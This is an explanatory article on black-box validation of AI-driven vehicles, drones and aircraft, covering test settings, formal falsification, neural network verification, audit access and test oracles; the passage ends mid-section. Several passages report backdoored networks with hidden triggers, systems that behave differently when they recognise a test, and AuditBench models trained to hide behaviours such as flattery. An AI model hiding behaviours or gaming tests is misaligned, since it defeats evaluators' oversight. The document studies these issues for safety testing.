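# Black-box validation of AI in autonomous systems: experiments, fuzzing, penetration testing, AI-generated tests and real-world trials

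## What black-box validation is

Black-box validation is a way of judging a machine by its behaviour, without relying on knowledge of the code, data or circuitry behind it. Testers put the machine into a situation, record what it does, and compare that with what it should have done. Engineers use it on self-driving cars, drones, robots and aircraft systems, in tests that range from short computer simulations to driving in ordinary traffic.

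### Autonomous systems and learned components

An autonomous system perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions towards a goal, with nobody controlling each step. Ebert and Weyrich (2019), in an overview for *IEEE Software*, contrast it with an automated system, which follows a sequence of actions that engineers set in advance and that it cannot change. An automatic car wash is automated, while a car that finds its own way across a busy junction is autonomous. The boundary is gradual, and they divide it into five steps: assisted, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated.

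The law uses "automated" for autonomous cars. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can do the whole driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering and braking, which happen over milliseconds, and lane choice and overtaking, which happen over seconds, but not the choice of destination. An ADS does this only within its operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, times of day and traffic its makers designed it for. If that domain is dry city streets in daylight, good test results there don't show how the car copes with snow.

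Many of these machines contain learned components, usually deep neural networks. Such a network learns to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post by training on examples, not from a rule written by a programmer. *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars* concludes that nobody can review the source code to find out whether the system is safe, which is one reason testers of AI turn to black-box methods. Training can also leave unintended gaps. Ebert and Weyrich, in *Validierung Automatisierter und Autonomer Fahrzeuge*, a German companion to their overview, describe a car that has learned to ignore white clouds in the background and then crashes into a real obstacle that looks like one. They add that this has happened, and the English overview mentions an automated car that mistook a white truck for a cloud.

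### Verification, validation and failure

Engineers use "verification" to mean checking whether a system meets its written requirements, and "validation" to mean checking whether it does its intended job in its real setting. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) draw this distinction for machines in which software and physical parts interact over time, such as cars, aircraft and planetary rovers.

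Ebert and Weyrich describe an accident that illustrates the gap between the two. A driver had a heart attack and could no longer supervise an automated vehicle, which carried on, steered to avoid a tree, and killed a mother and child. In the German article, they conclude that the requirements were inadequate. If they are right, checking the vehicle against those requirements would not have exposed the problem.

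"Failure" also has more than one meaning. The European Commission defines a fault as an abnormal condition in hardware or software, and a failure as the end of some intended behaviour because of a fault. But a camera system can overlook a pedestrian in low sun even when every part works and the software has no bug in the usual sense. The Commission puts such cases under a separate heading, operational safety, which covers hazards from missed detections, bad weather and foreseeable misuse. Corso and colleagues define failure more broadly, as any violation of the safety specification, whatever the cause. From here on, "failure" has this broader meaning, because a black-box tester sees the collision but not its cause.

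The system under test is the machine, or the part of it, whose behaviour the test examines. A scenario is a description of a course of events, including the actors, road and weather. A disturbance is anything in the environment that the tester varies to provoke a failure, such as another car's braking or sensor noise. The test oracle is the rule for deciding whether a run passed or failed. Coverage measures how many of the possible situations the tests have exercised.

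### From a model to the open road

Testers can choose from a series of settings, each of which replaces something simulated in the previous one with something real. The definitions below come from the European Commission.

Model-in-the-loop testing is the lowest level, where the driving algorithm exists only as a high-level model on an ordinary computer. Software-in-the-loop testing replaces the model with the executable code, still on an ordinary computer. Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the final software on the final hardware of some part of the vehicle, with its inputs and outputs connected to a simulation. Ebert and Weyrich give the example of a real camera pointed at a screen that plays traffic videos. A screen doesn't work for radar, so a more elaborate version uses moving robots in place of the other vehicles, which gives the radar and the lidar (a sensor that measures distance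 with laser light) solid objects to detect.

Vehicle-in-the-loop testing puts a complete real car into a virtual environment, either on a test bed or on a track. In the variant that Ebert and Weyrich describe, a person drives across empty ground while watching simulated traffic. The driver feels the real forces of braking and turning but has nothing to hit. A test track, or proving ground, is a closed site where dummies can stand in for other road users. The final stage is testing on public roads.

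The upper steps are more realistic, but the tester has less control and failures have worse consequences. For example, a tester can't arrange for a child to run out in front of a car on a public road. Road driving also produces a lot of data. Ebert and Weyrich say a single stereo camera produces 100 gigabytes per kilometre, while their later InfoQ article, *Validation of Autonomous Systems*, gives 100 gigabytes per minute. The two rates match only at 60 kilometres per hour, so the figure is best treated as an order of magnitude.

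Simulated tests also differ in whether the simulated world reacts. In an open-loop test, the system receives a recording that its actions don't change. If the car under test brakes earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind it does not slow down. In a closed-loop test, the simulated traffic responds to what the system does. Open-loop tests are good enough for checking whether a camera system recognises a cyclist, but they are a poor guide to whether a car can merge into a queue, because merging depends on how other drivers respond.

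Regulators do not accept the lower steps alone. The European Commission allows manufacturers to use simulation, track tests and road tests for approval, but simulation alone is not enough, and the approval authority must itself conduct or witness a minimum set of tests. The United Nations is moving in the same direction. UN News (2026) reported in June that under the new global rules manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world testing as required parts of validation, together with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. According to a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, the package's draft regulation on vehicle approval will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of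 the participating parties object by the end of January 2027.

### Ebert and Weyrich's grid

The ladder describes where a test takes place, but not how much the tester knows about the system or how much of the work a computer can do. Ebert and Weyrich sort the common methods by these two factors, with a horizontal axis between white-box and black-box and a vertical axis between manual and automatic. Automation matters to them because every software update is a reason to run tests again.

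| | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Simulation with model, software or hardware in the loop | Simulation with model or software in the loop; brute-force use in the real world; intelligent validation |
| Manual | Function tests; fault injection; negative requirements; failure mode and effects analysis and fault tree analysis; simulation with model, software or hardware in the loop | Experiments and empirical test strategies; simulation with model or software in the loop; brute-force use in the real world; tests of specific qualities, such as penetration testing and usability |

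Fault injection means causing faults on purpose, for instance by varying a voltage or irradiating a chip until a bit flips. Negative requirements describe what must not happen, including misuse and abuse. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the ways each part can fail and works out the consequences, while fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to possible causes. Penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into the system. "Brute force" is Ebert and Weyrich's name for putting the finished system on real roads with real traffic and recording what happens. In intelligent validation, software selects or creates the tests. Ebert and Weyrich's version includes a six-step procedure for retesting after an update.

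Simulation appears in all four boxes of the grid and brute force in two, so the boxes separate ways of using a method rather than the methods themselves. The German figure shows this more clearly for brute force, where people pick the scenarios in the manual box and the system runs through a wide variety of them in the automatic box. The English figure puts function testing on the white-box side, but Ebert and Weyrich explain in the German text that it can be either. It is white-box testing when the tester measures which lines of code a test touched, and black-box testing when the tester picks the same test from a list of scenarios. Fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of random or altered inputs, is not in the figure and appears only in the accompanying table, in the same row as penetration testing.

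*A Survey of Validation and Verification Methods for AI-Based Vehicle Functions* (Aslandere and Durak, 2025) groups the methods differently, into synthetic test environments, statistical methods that work on data, and methods that examine the deep-learning algorithm.

A bigger difficulty is that "black box" on the horizontal axis has two definitions. In *IEEE Software*, Ebert and Weyrich write that it means having no insight into "the method and coverage". This describes the testing, and means that nobody can tell how much the tests have covered. Their second English version, *Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), and the later InfoQ article use nearly the same words. In the German version, black box means that the tester has no insight into the tested software and data, or does not need any.

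These properties are separate, since someone who knows nothing about a car's software can still keep an exact list of the junctions, speeds and weather conditions tried so far. The German figure lists the generation of function tests "with known functional or situational coverage" among the automatic black-box methods, which would be a contradiction under the English definition. The German sense is also much closer to how Corso and colleagues and most other researchers use the term. From here on, "black-box" means testing with no knowledge of the system's internals, "white-box" means testing with full knowledge of them, and "grey-box" means testing with some.

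### The ratings, and how far to trust them

In *IEEE Software*, Ebert and Weyrich also rate each method plus, zero or minus for coverage, effectiveness and efficiency. These are their ratings for the main black-box methods, with their reasons summarized.

| Method | Coverage | Effectiveness | Efficiency | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments and empirical test strategies | + | + | 0 | Test cases are fairly easy to frame, but the work is laborious and hardly automated |
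| Penetration testing and fuzzing | − | − | + | Well established for security, but often too little to validate a complete system |
| Brute-force use in the real world | 0 | + | − | Closest to reality, but most test cases are redundant |
| Intelligent validation | + | + | + | Automates much of the work, but takes effort and computing power to set up |

The marks are the authors' judgements, not measurements. They come with no key or data, and some differ between two articles published in the same month. Penetration testing and fuzzing get a minus for effectiveness in *IEEE Software* but a zero in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. Function testing drops from a plus to a zero, and fault injection from a plus to a minus. Some comments also conflict, such as those on brute force, which list "comprehensive view and coverage" as a strength and "unclear coverage" as a weakness.

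The plus for coverage in the experiments row is probably weak evidence of how well experiments cover traffic situations. Ebert and Weyrich's examples are load, performance and heat tests, and the strength they name is that such tests cover a wide range of electrical systems.

Intelligent validation is the only black-box method with three pluses in Ebert and Weyrich's 2019 table, and they were developing it themselves. *Systematic Validation for Automated Driving* (Ebert and Weyrich, 2021) presents Robo-Test, a University of Stuttgart venture for AI-based test selection, and mentions patent filings since 2019. Ebert and Weyrich acknowledged in the 2019 table that few methods and tools of this kind existed yet. *AI-Based Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ebert, Weyrich and Vietz, 2023) later offered a method for generating test cases automatically, along with a case study. The 2019 rating is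 better read as a forecast by people with a stake in the answer, though none of this makes it wrong. The table's other ratings are useful mainly as hypotheses to check against experiments.

### The formal picture

Corso and colleagues define the problem mathematically in a way that applies equally to cars, drones and aircraft. They call a system a black box if its internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. The second condition matters in practice because a system can be a black box even to a manufacturer that has all of its code and neural network weights. Analysts can prove certain properties of small networks from their weights, but this is generally infeasible for networks with millions or billions of weights, so testers have to rely on observing the system's behaviour.

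The setup has a system, an environment, and a safety property, written ψ, which states that some bad event never happens. An adversary, which is simply whatever procedure picks the tests, chooses a sequence of disturbances x. The system and the environment are otherwise fixed, so x determines everything that follows. The result is a trajectory, the state of the world at each moment from start to finish:

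s = f(x)

The tester does not need to know what is inside f, only to put in an x, run the simulation, and check whether the resulting trajectory satisfies ψ. For two aircraft, ψ might be that they are never within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Because ψ depends on both aircraft, the tester has to examine the system together with its surroundings.

Safety properties suit this approach because a single bad run can refute one. A liveness property, which states that something good will eventually happen, is harder to refute. A car that has not yet arrived may still arrive later, and showing that it never will takes a formal argument.

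Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Falsification is the search for any x at all for which f(x) violates ψ. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable x among those that cause a violation, and for this the tester needs a model p(x) of how likely each sequence of disturbances is in the real environment. Failure probability estimation asks how often violations occur overall:

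P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]

The term in the curly brackets is 1 if a run violates the property and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over disturbances drawn from p(x).

For example, testers might check the property that a self-driving car never touches the car it is following. The disturbance is how hard the front car brakes, chosen anew every tenth of a second. Falsification might find a crash in which the front car brakes ten times a second, which no driver does. That crash may still expose a weakness in the software, but it says little about the danger on the road. Most-likely failure analysis would instead find something like one hard stop at short range. Neither result gives the crash rate, because a system with thousands of extremely rare ways to fail can crash less often than a system with one way that occurs every week. The two tasks that use p(x) also depend on how accurate p(x) is,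 and testers have to build it from data or expert opinion.

The search is hard even in this example. With five levels of braking and ten choices a second, a ten-second run has 5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, possible disturbance sequences. Real scenarios have more actors and finer choices. By the time a system is mature enough for this kind of testing, the remaining failures may be extremely rare, so random sampling can take a very large number of runs without finding one.

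Corso and colleagues allow testers to deem a system safe if an adequate exploration of the disturbances has found no failure, or if the estimated failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. Neither result proves that the system is safe. Formal verification can prove the absence of failures when analysts have a workable mathematical model, but a black-box tester would need a prohibitively large, possibly infinite, number of runs to do the same. More runs without a failure do raise confidence, by an amount that depends on which runs the tester chose and how faithfully f reproduces the real world.

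## Choosing how much inside access to use

A manufacturer has the weights of its own driving network and can decide how much to use them in testing, while a regulator or university group usually has to work with whatever access it gets. Both benefit from knowing what a tester loses by looking only at behaviour, which depends on what white-box methods can currently do with a learned component.

### What a proof about a neural network proves

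For a neural network, formal verification means proving that the output has a stated property for every input in a stated range.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range from −1 to 1. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is z = y₁ + y₂. Suppose we want to prove that z never exceeds 3.

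The method that needs the least computation carries ranges forward layer by layer. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so z lies between −4 and 4, which doesn't prove the property. The range is too wide because the method treats y₁ and y₂ as independent, when they can't both be 2. Keeping track of the original inputs fixes this by showing that z = 2x₁, which never exceeds 2. Splitting the range of x₂ in half also works. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, then y₁ is at most 2 and y₂ is at most 1, so z is at most 3. The other half gives the same limit, which completes the proof.

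Most real networks also contain neurons that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Each of these neurons has two states, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of states. Good verifiers rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, but verification is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case.

### The networks that verifiers can handle

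*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how current tools performed on a shared set of problems. These are some of the results for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner.

| Network | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, turn advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
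| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| VGG16, image classification | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

ACAS Xu consists of 45 neural networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first tried to verify them, some cases took days and others never finished. Three tools can now settle all 186 cases within a limit of about two minutes each.

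Corso and colleagues stated that networks with millions of parameters are generally too large for proof. The VGG16 result makes that statement partly out of date, but the properties proved are narrow. Each proof shows that the label of a single photograph stays the same when certain pixels change by a limited amount, and it doesn't cover other photographs.

Parameter count is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers have less than a thousandth of VGG16's parameters, yet the winner left 77 of their 200 cases unresolved, partly because the benchmark's designers had removed the easy cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this benchmark is bad at exposing false proofs. The designers had also removed the cases where they could find a counterexample, so a tool that answered "proved" every time could get full marks.

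The traffic sign result is the most worrying for driving. No tool proved any of the 45 cases, and the winner found counterexamples for 36. The most accurate of the three networks had recognised 96% of German test signs. These networks are unusual because their weights are simplified to plus or minus one to save computing power, so the result may not apply to the networks car makers use.

Current driving and robot models are much larger than VGG16. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, released for driving research in January 2026, has about 10 billion parameters, roughly 70 times as many. OpenVLA, a robot-control model from 2024, has 7 billion, roughly 50 times as many. Both are transformers. For GPT-2, a transformer language model with 124 million parameters, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certified results for attention in the first two layers. These results are far from a proof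 about what the model outputs.

The limit on what verifiers can prove is moving. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the work over several graphics processors because memory is often the first resource to run out. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the verifier that finished second in the competition, in two months with an AI coding agent. Even so, a proof about a complete driving model on a public road looks a long way off.

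### Attacks that use gradients

White-box access also helps find failures. A network's gradient measures how much its output would change if each input changed slightly. To fool a sign classifier, an attacker computes the gradient of the correct label's score, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score, pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range, and repeats.

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all pixels at once. Someone without the weights could estimate it by changing one value at a time, but a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so each step would take thousands of runs. Attackers can also develop the attack on a network they own and hope it transfers to the target. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient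 versions of white-box ones.

Two of the simpler competition entries ran on the same type of machine, so comparing them gives a rough check of this. SuperSimple uses gradients to look for counterexamples, while SobolBox only queries the network. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, SobolBox found 42 of the 47 known counterexamples and SuperSimple found 38. On a sentence classifier with 30 inputs and a limit of 20 seconds per case, SobolBox found 203 of the 662 and SuperSimple found all of them. On a third benchmark, with 792 inputs, both found all eight. Gradients can therefore make a large difference, but they don't always, and the number of inputs alone doesn't predict when they will.

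Gradients are harder to compute for a whole vehicle than for a single network. The network alone is enough to compute the gradient from pixels to a label, but the gradient from another car's braking to a crash also passes through the simulator, the physics and any hand-written planning code. Few testers have all of these in differentiable form.

### Neuron coverage

Software testers often measure what share of a program's code their tests have run. This measure is almost useless for a neural network, since a single image can run every line. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output has exceeded a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

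DeepXplore generated inputs that activated new neurons and made several networks trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors, some in networks that steer cars. But it could have found many of those errors by searching for disagreement alone.

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested the measure more directly by adding a reward for coverage to existing attack algorithms and examining the resulting test inputs. As coverage rose, the inputs revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and were more skewed towards certain predicted classes. A likely reason is that a strange image can activate a neuron without resembling anything a camera would see, and most behaviour depends on combinations of neurons. High neuron coverage is therefore weak evidence that a test set is good, and testers shouldn't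 use it as a reason to stop testing.

### Why most testers work from outside

Four arguments for black-box testing come up repeatedly, and they are not equally good.

The most familiar argument for black-box testing is that a network's decision rule lies in its weights, where nobody can read it. This is a good argument against relying on code review but not against white-box testing in general, because verifiers and gradient attacks work directly on the weights and don't need a human to understand them.

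The argument that proof doesn't scale is stronger. It has weakened since Corso and colleagues wrote in 2020, but it still holds for models with billions of parameters. However, it applies only to proof, since gradient attacks work on very large networks too.

Safety depends on the system together with its surroundings. A proof that a network recognises a pedestrian in a noisy image doesn't show that the car will stop in time. Verifiers can include the surroundings if someone can describe them mathematically, as some of the competition's benchmarks do. One benchmark combines a drone's controller with a small network that imitates the drone's motion, to check whether flight remains stable. The winner proved 68 of the 80 cases and found counterexamples for the other 12, but the benchmark has only 275 parameters.

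Another benchmark tests a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. It puts an image generator in front of the controller, so the verifier has to consider only the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the scene. Several tools settled all 60 cases. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real taxiway may look different. A junction full of cyclists and pedestrians has no comparably compact model, so the argument about surroundings is probably the best of the four for driving.

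The last argument is that regulators, customers and researchers often have no inside access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of the leading AI models mostly get black-box access, at the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that they often get only days to do the work. Both papers are about general-purpose AI models, but car makers also have trade secrets to protect.

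Black-box methods can work with very little access to the system. Stanford AI Lab describes a test of an aircraft collision avoidance system in which researchers found failures even though they could set only the seed of the random number generator. They could not see the simulator's state or choose the disturbances directly. This explains why outsiders use black-box methods, but a manufacturer still has no reason to ignore what it knows about its own system. Legislators could also give regulators more access.

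### The case against relying on black-box tests

Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors need more than query access to a system. Their evidence comes mostly from image classifiers and language models, so some of it does not apply directly to vehicles.

Their most serious objection is that black-box testers can miss failures with unlikely triggers, because they can't try every input and have to guess which ones matter. If somebody has trained a network to misread a stop sign with one particular sticker on it, ordinary tests will almost certainly miss this backdoor. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) formalizes the objection for language models. In the worst case, the number of queries a verifier needs, if it can only send queries, is proportional to the number of possible inputs, so better test selection can't completely remove the problem.

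They also point out that black-box access keeps testers from seeing how each part of a system performs. In a car, an emergency braking function could keep compensating for a poor planner, and the car might appear to drive well. A developer who knows the tests can tune the system to pass them. When a test finds a failure, the tester knows which input caused it but has little information about why, so retraining on that input may leave the underlying fault in place.

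Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. This may be the most useful part of their proposal for vehicles, because a tester who learns that the training data contains few night-time drives knows to test night driving next, without seeing the model's weights.

Because developers worry about leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work at the developer's site or run white-box analyses through an interface that never releases the weights. They compare on-site auditing to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors.

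### What later work has added

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have, partly because the same test works on systems with completely different internals. It also argues that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this is too strong, because a system can behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars whose software recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Measurements on the road exposed the difference. Those were also black-box tests, so the lesson is partly to choose tests that the system can't recognise.

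Two 2026 experiments on language models gave different results on the value of inside access. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's internal activations to test whether a concept such as gender affects its decisions. The method often found substantial bias where a standard black-box test found little, and a different black-box test then confirmed the bias.

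In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattery, and not to admit it. An AI investigator then tried to identify the behaviour, and succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, was a black-box one in which a second model writes many varied texts for the target to continue. No white-box tool did as well. However, the researchers found that the investigator, a fairly small model, often failed to use good evidence, so better investigators might get more out of the white-box tools.

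Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) answer this question most directly in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the target they could see. Extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than extra access in estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Access was decisive, however, in detecting that a developer had swapped in the response to a different input.

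Goyal and colleagues did not study vehicles, but a crash rate is also an average over many runs, so more runs would probably help more than inspecting the weights. Detecting a car that behaves differently under test is closer to the swapped-response task. If the comparison holds, Casper and colleagues are right about hidden triggers and deliberate deception, but much less right about measuring ordinary performance.

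### Grey-box testing and end-to-end models

Many driving systems are modular. A perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects, a prediction module estimates where they will go, a planner chooses a path, and a controller steers and brakes. Testers can often read the data passed between the modules even when they can't read the modules themselves, which allows a compromise between no inside access and full access.

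If a car brakes too late for a cyclist, a log of the object list and the planner's state shows whether the cyclist appeared on the list late or the planner reacted slowly to an entry that was there in time. The tester can also check modules separately, for instance by giving the planner a perfect object list. If the car still brakes late, perception is not the only problem.

Module tests need fewer resources than full simulations and make causes easier to identify, but they can't replace tests of the whole system. A perception module might lose a cyclist for a tenth of a second, a trivial error by its own test's standards, while the planner restarts its estimate of the cyclist's speed each time. The car could then crash even though both modules passed their tests. Stanford AI Lab lists such interactions between components among the failures that testing has to discover.

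End-to-end driving models make inside access much less useful. A single network turns camera images into a path or steering commands, and in the purest version there is no object list to log and no separate planner to test. The tester can examine only the whole system's behaviour and millions of internal numbers that have no agreed meaning.

Some end-to-end models produce readable intermediate outputs. UniAD, a 2023 research model, trains its stages together but still outputs tracked objects and a map. Its planner works from internal vectors rather than the displayed boxes, so a correct box doesn't prove that the planner took the object into account. Alpamayo 1 produces a written account of its reasoning, but Casper and colleagues warn that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them. Testers should assume the same of driving models until someone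 shows otherwise. One check is to alter the scene so that the stated reason no longer applies and see whether the driving changes.

### Which question needs which access

| Question | Access to ask for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the vehicle crash in stated conditions? | Black-box, with data on how common the conditions are | Rare crashes take many runs |
| Can a plausible disturbance make it crash? | Black-box | Finding nothing proves nothing |
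| Which part caused a failure? | Grey-box logs and module tests | End-to-end models may have no readable parts |
| Can small image changes fool the perception network? | White-box gradients | A fooled network need not mean a crash |
| Does a property hold for every input in a range? | White-box verification | Small networks or narrow ranges only |
| Is there a hidden trigger, or different behaviour under test? | White-box and training data, plus tests the system can't recognise | No current method can rule it out in a large model |
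| Where are the tests likely to have gaps? | Training data and the developer's own results | Depends on honest records |

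## Defining failure and building the test environment

Every test needs a rule that separates a pass from a failure and an environment to run in. A mistake in either can produce a wrong verdict, however much access the tester has to the system.

### From a wish to a formula

"Keep a safe distance" is a sensible wish, but a computer can't check it until someone says how far, from what and for how long. Corso and colleagues report that testers often prefer formal languages for this, because they leave less room for interpretation and let a computer score each run. A widely used one is signal temporal logic, which describes how measured quantities such as distance and speed may behave over time. In this logic, "always keep at least 2 metres' gap" becomes:

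□ (d(t) − 2 ≥ 0)

Here d(t) is the gap in metres at time t, and the square means "always". A diamond, ◊, means "eventually", and either symbol can carry a time limit. For example, ◊[0,100] (d_goal < 10) requires a car to come within 10 feet of its destination in the next 100 seconds. The limit makes the rule testable, because a car that hasn't arrived after 100 seconds has failed.

The robustness score measures how far a run was from breaking the rule. For the 2-metre rule, the tester subtracts 2 from the gap at each moment and takes the smallest result.

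| Time | Gap in run A | Margin | Gap in run B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6.0 m | +4.0 | 6.0 m | +4.0 |
| 1 s | 3.8 m | +1.8 | 3.1 m | +1.1 |
| 2 s | 2.6 m | **+0.6** | 1.5 m | **−0.5** |
| 3 s | 3.3 m | +1.3 | 2.4 m | +0.4 |

Run A scores +0.6 and passes. Run B scores −0.5 and fails, even though the car restores the gap a second later. The score also gives a search algorithm a direction to follow, which a pass or fail result does not.

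Longer rules combine margins. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "eventually" takes the largest over time. In the earlier aircraft rule, 500 feet of horizontal or 100 feet of vertical separation is enough, so the margin at each moment is the larger of d_h − 500 and d_v − 100. Aircraft at the same altitude but 3,000 feet apart get a margin of 2,500, while aircraft 400 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet vertically get only 50. Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large values can dominate these combined margins. Rescaling helps, but the tester needs to know each quantity's range, which isn't always possible.

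A score also ignores whatever its formula leaves out. A gap of 2.6 metres scores +0.6 both in a traffic queue and at 100 km/h, where it is dangerous. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), a study of testing with two simulators, used a different failure rule for each scenario. With a crossing pedestrian, a run failed if the car came within 1 metre while moving, so a pedestrian walking up to a stopped car didn't count as a failure. When another car cut in, the run failed if the time to collision fell below half a second. In a motorway lane change, it failed if the gap fell below 0.5 metres or the car ended more than 2 metres from its goal. The motorway rule counts near-collisions and missed destinations together, so its number of failures isn't the number of dangerous runs.

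### The oracle problem

Even a precise rule can lead to a verdict that no reasonable person would accept. Deciding what counts as correct is difficult, and software testers call this the oracle problem.

Some collisions are unavoidable. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 12 metres to stop, so braking can't prevent a crash if a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead. The car hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h if it brakes at once, but at about 43 km/h if it brakes half a second later. Both runs fail if the test requires no collisions, though the pedestrian is much more likely to survive the first.

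Other road users cause many of the crashes that automatic test generators find. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) collects several published counts. Other vehicles were responsible for 151 of the 192 accidents generated by the tool AV-Fuzzer, 10 of the 31 generated by DriveFuzz, and all 1,109 generated by a method that gave the other cars random starting points and constant speeds. A developer who treated all these accidents as faults of the system under test would waste a lot of time. But good drivers avoid many crashes that would have been someone else's fault, so discarding every crash that another vehicle caused would hide a system's failure to drive defensively.

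The opposite mistake is a test that is too easy to pass. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that reaches a green light at a speed where it doesn't need to react. The car passes even if it didn't detect the light and would have driven through a red one.

Traffic rules can also conflict. Suppose a car must leave 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist and must never cross a solid line, but a fallen cyclist is lying in a narrow lane. The car can wait, perhaps for a long time, or break one of the rules. If the test requires the car to obey every rule and arrive within a time limit, the car will fail whatever it does. One remedy is to rank the rules and check that the car broke only the least important one it could, but then someone has to justify the ranking.

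Some situations have no single right answer. When two cars reach a four-way stop together, either can reasonably go first. Developers often ask experts to judge test runs like this, but *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) warns that the experts' verdicts depend on experience and can be subjective.

### Metamorphic relations and reference drivers

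A tester who doesn't know the correct steering angle for an image may still know how the angle should change when the image changes. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation. The tester runs the system on an input, runs it again on a version altered in a known way, and compares the two outputs.

For example, light rain on a straight road should hardly affect the steering. If the steering angle is 3.0° for the dry image and 3.4° for the rainy one, and the tolerance is 1°, the pair passes. If the rainy image gives 9.0°, at least one of the angles is wrong, and the tester can tell without knowing the correct angle. Relations can also specify the direction of a change, such as requiring that thicker fog never make a car drive faster.

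The weakness is that a system can be consistently wrong. A car that overlooks a pedestrian in both dry and rainy weather satisfies the relation. DeepXplore's method of comparing several networks has the same weakness, since the networks can all make the same mistake.

The relation itself may also be false. For example, mirroring a car's steering commands may not mirror its path. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured a small test car whose turning radius averaged 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right. In simulation, its radius was about 0.98 metres in both directions. The relation would therefore hold in the simulator but fail on the real car, even if the driving software had no fault.

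Testers can use a reference-driver model to distinguish unavoidable collisions from failures. The model is a simple simulated driver with a stated reaction time and braking strength, and the tester runs it through the same scenario as the system under test. If the system crashes and the reference driver doesn't, the system has failed. If both crash, the tester treats the collision as unavoidable.

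The result depends heavily on the reference driver. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs 26 metres to stop. With a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, this driver crashes, so a crash by the system would not count as a failure, even though a machine that reacts in 0.3 seconds would stop in about 16 metres. Li and colleagues object to reference controllers in general because they can miss cases that a better controller would handle, and because building a really good one can be as hard as building the autopilot. A simple model also doesn't slow down beside a parked bus, as a careful human would in case a child is behind it.

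### From operating conditions to parameters

An operational design domain might read "city streets, in daylight, up to 50 km/h", but a simulator can't run that description. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) lists four levels of scenario that lead from such a description to a test: functional, abstract, logical and concrete.

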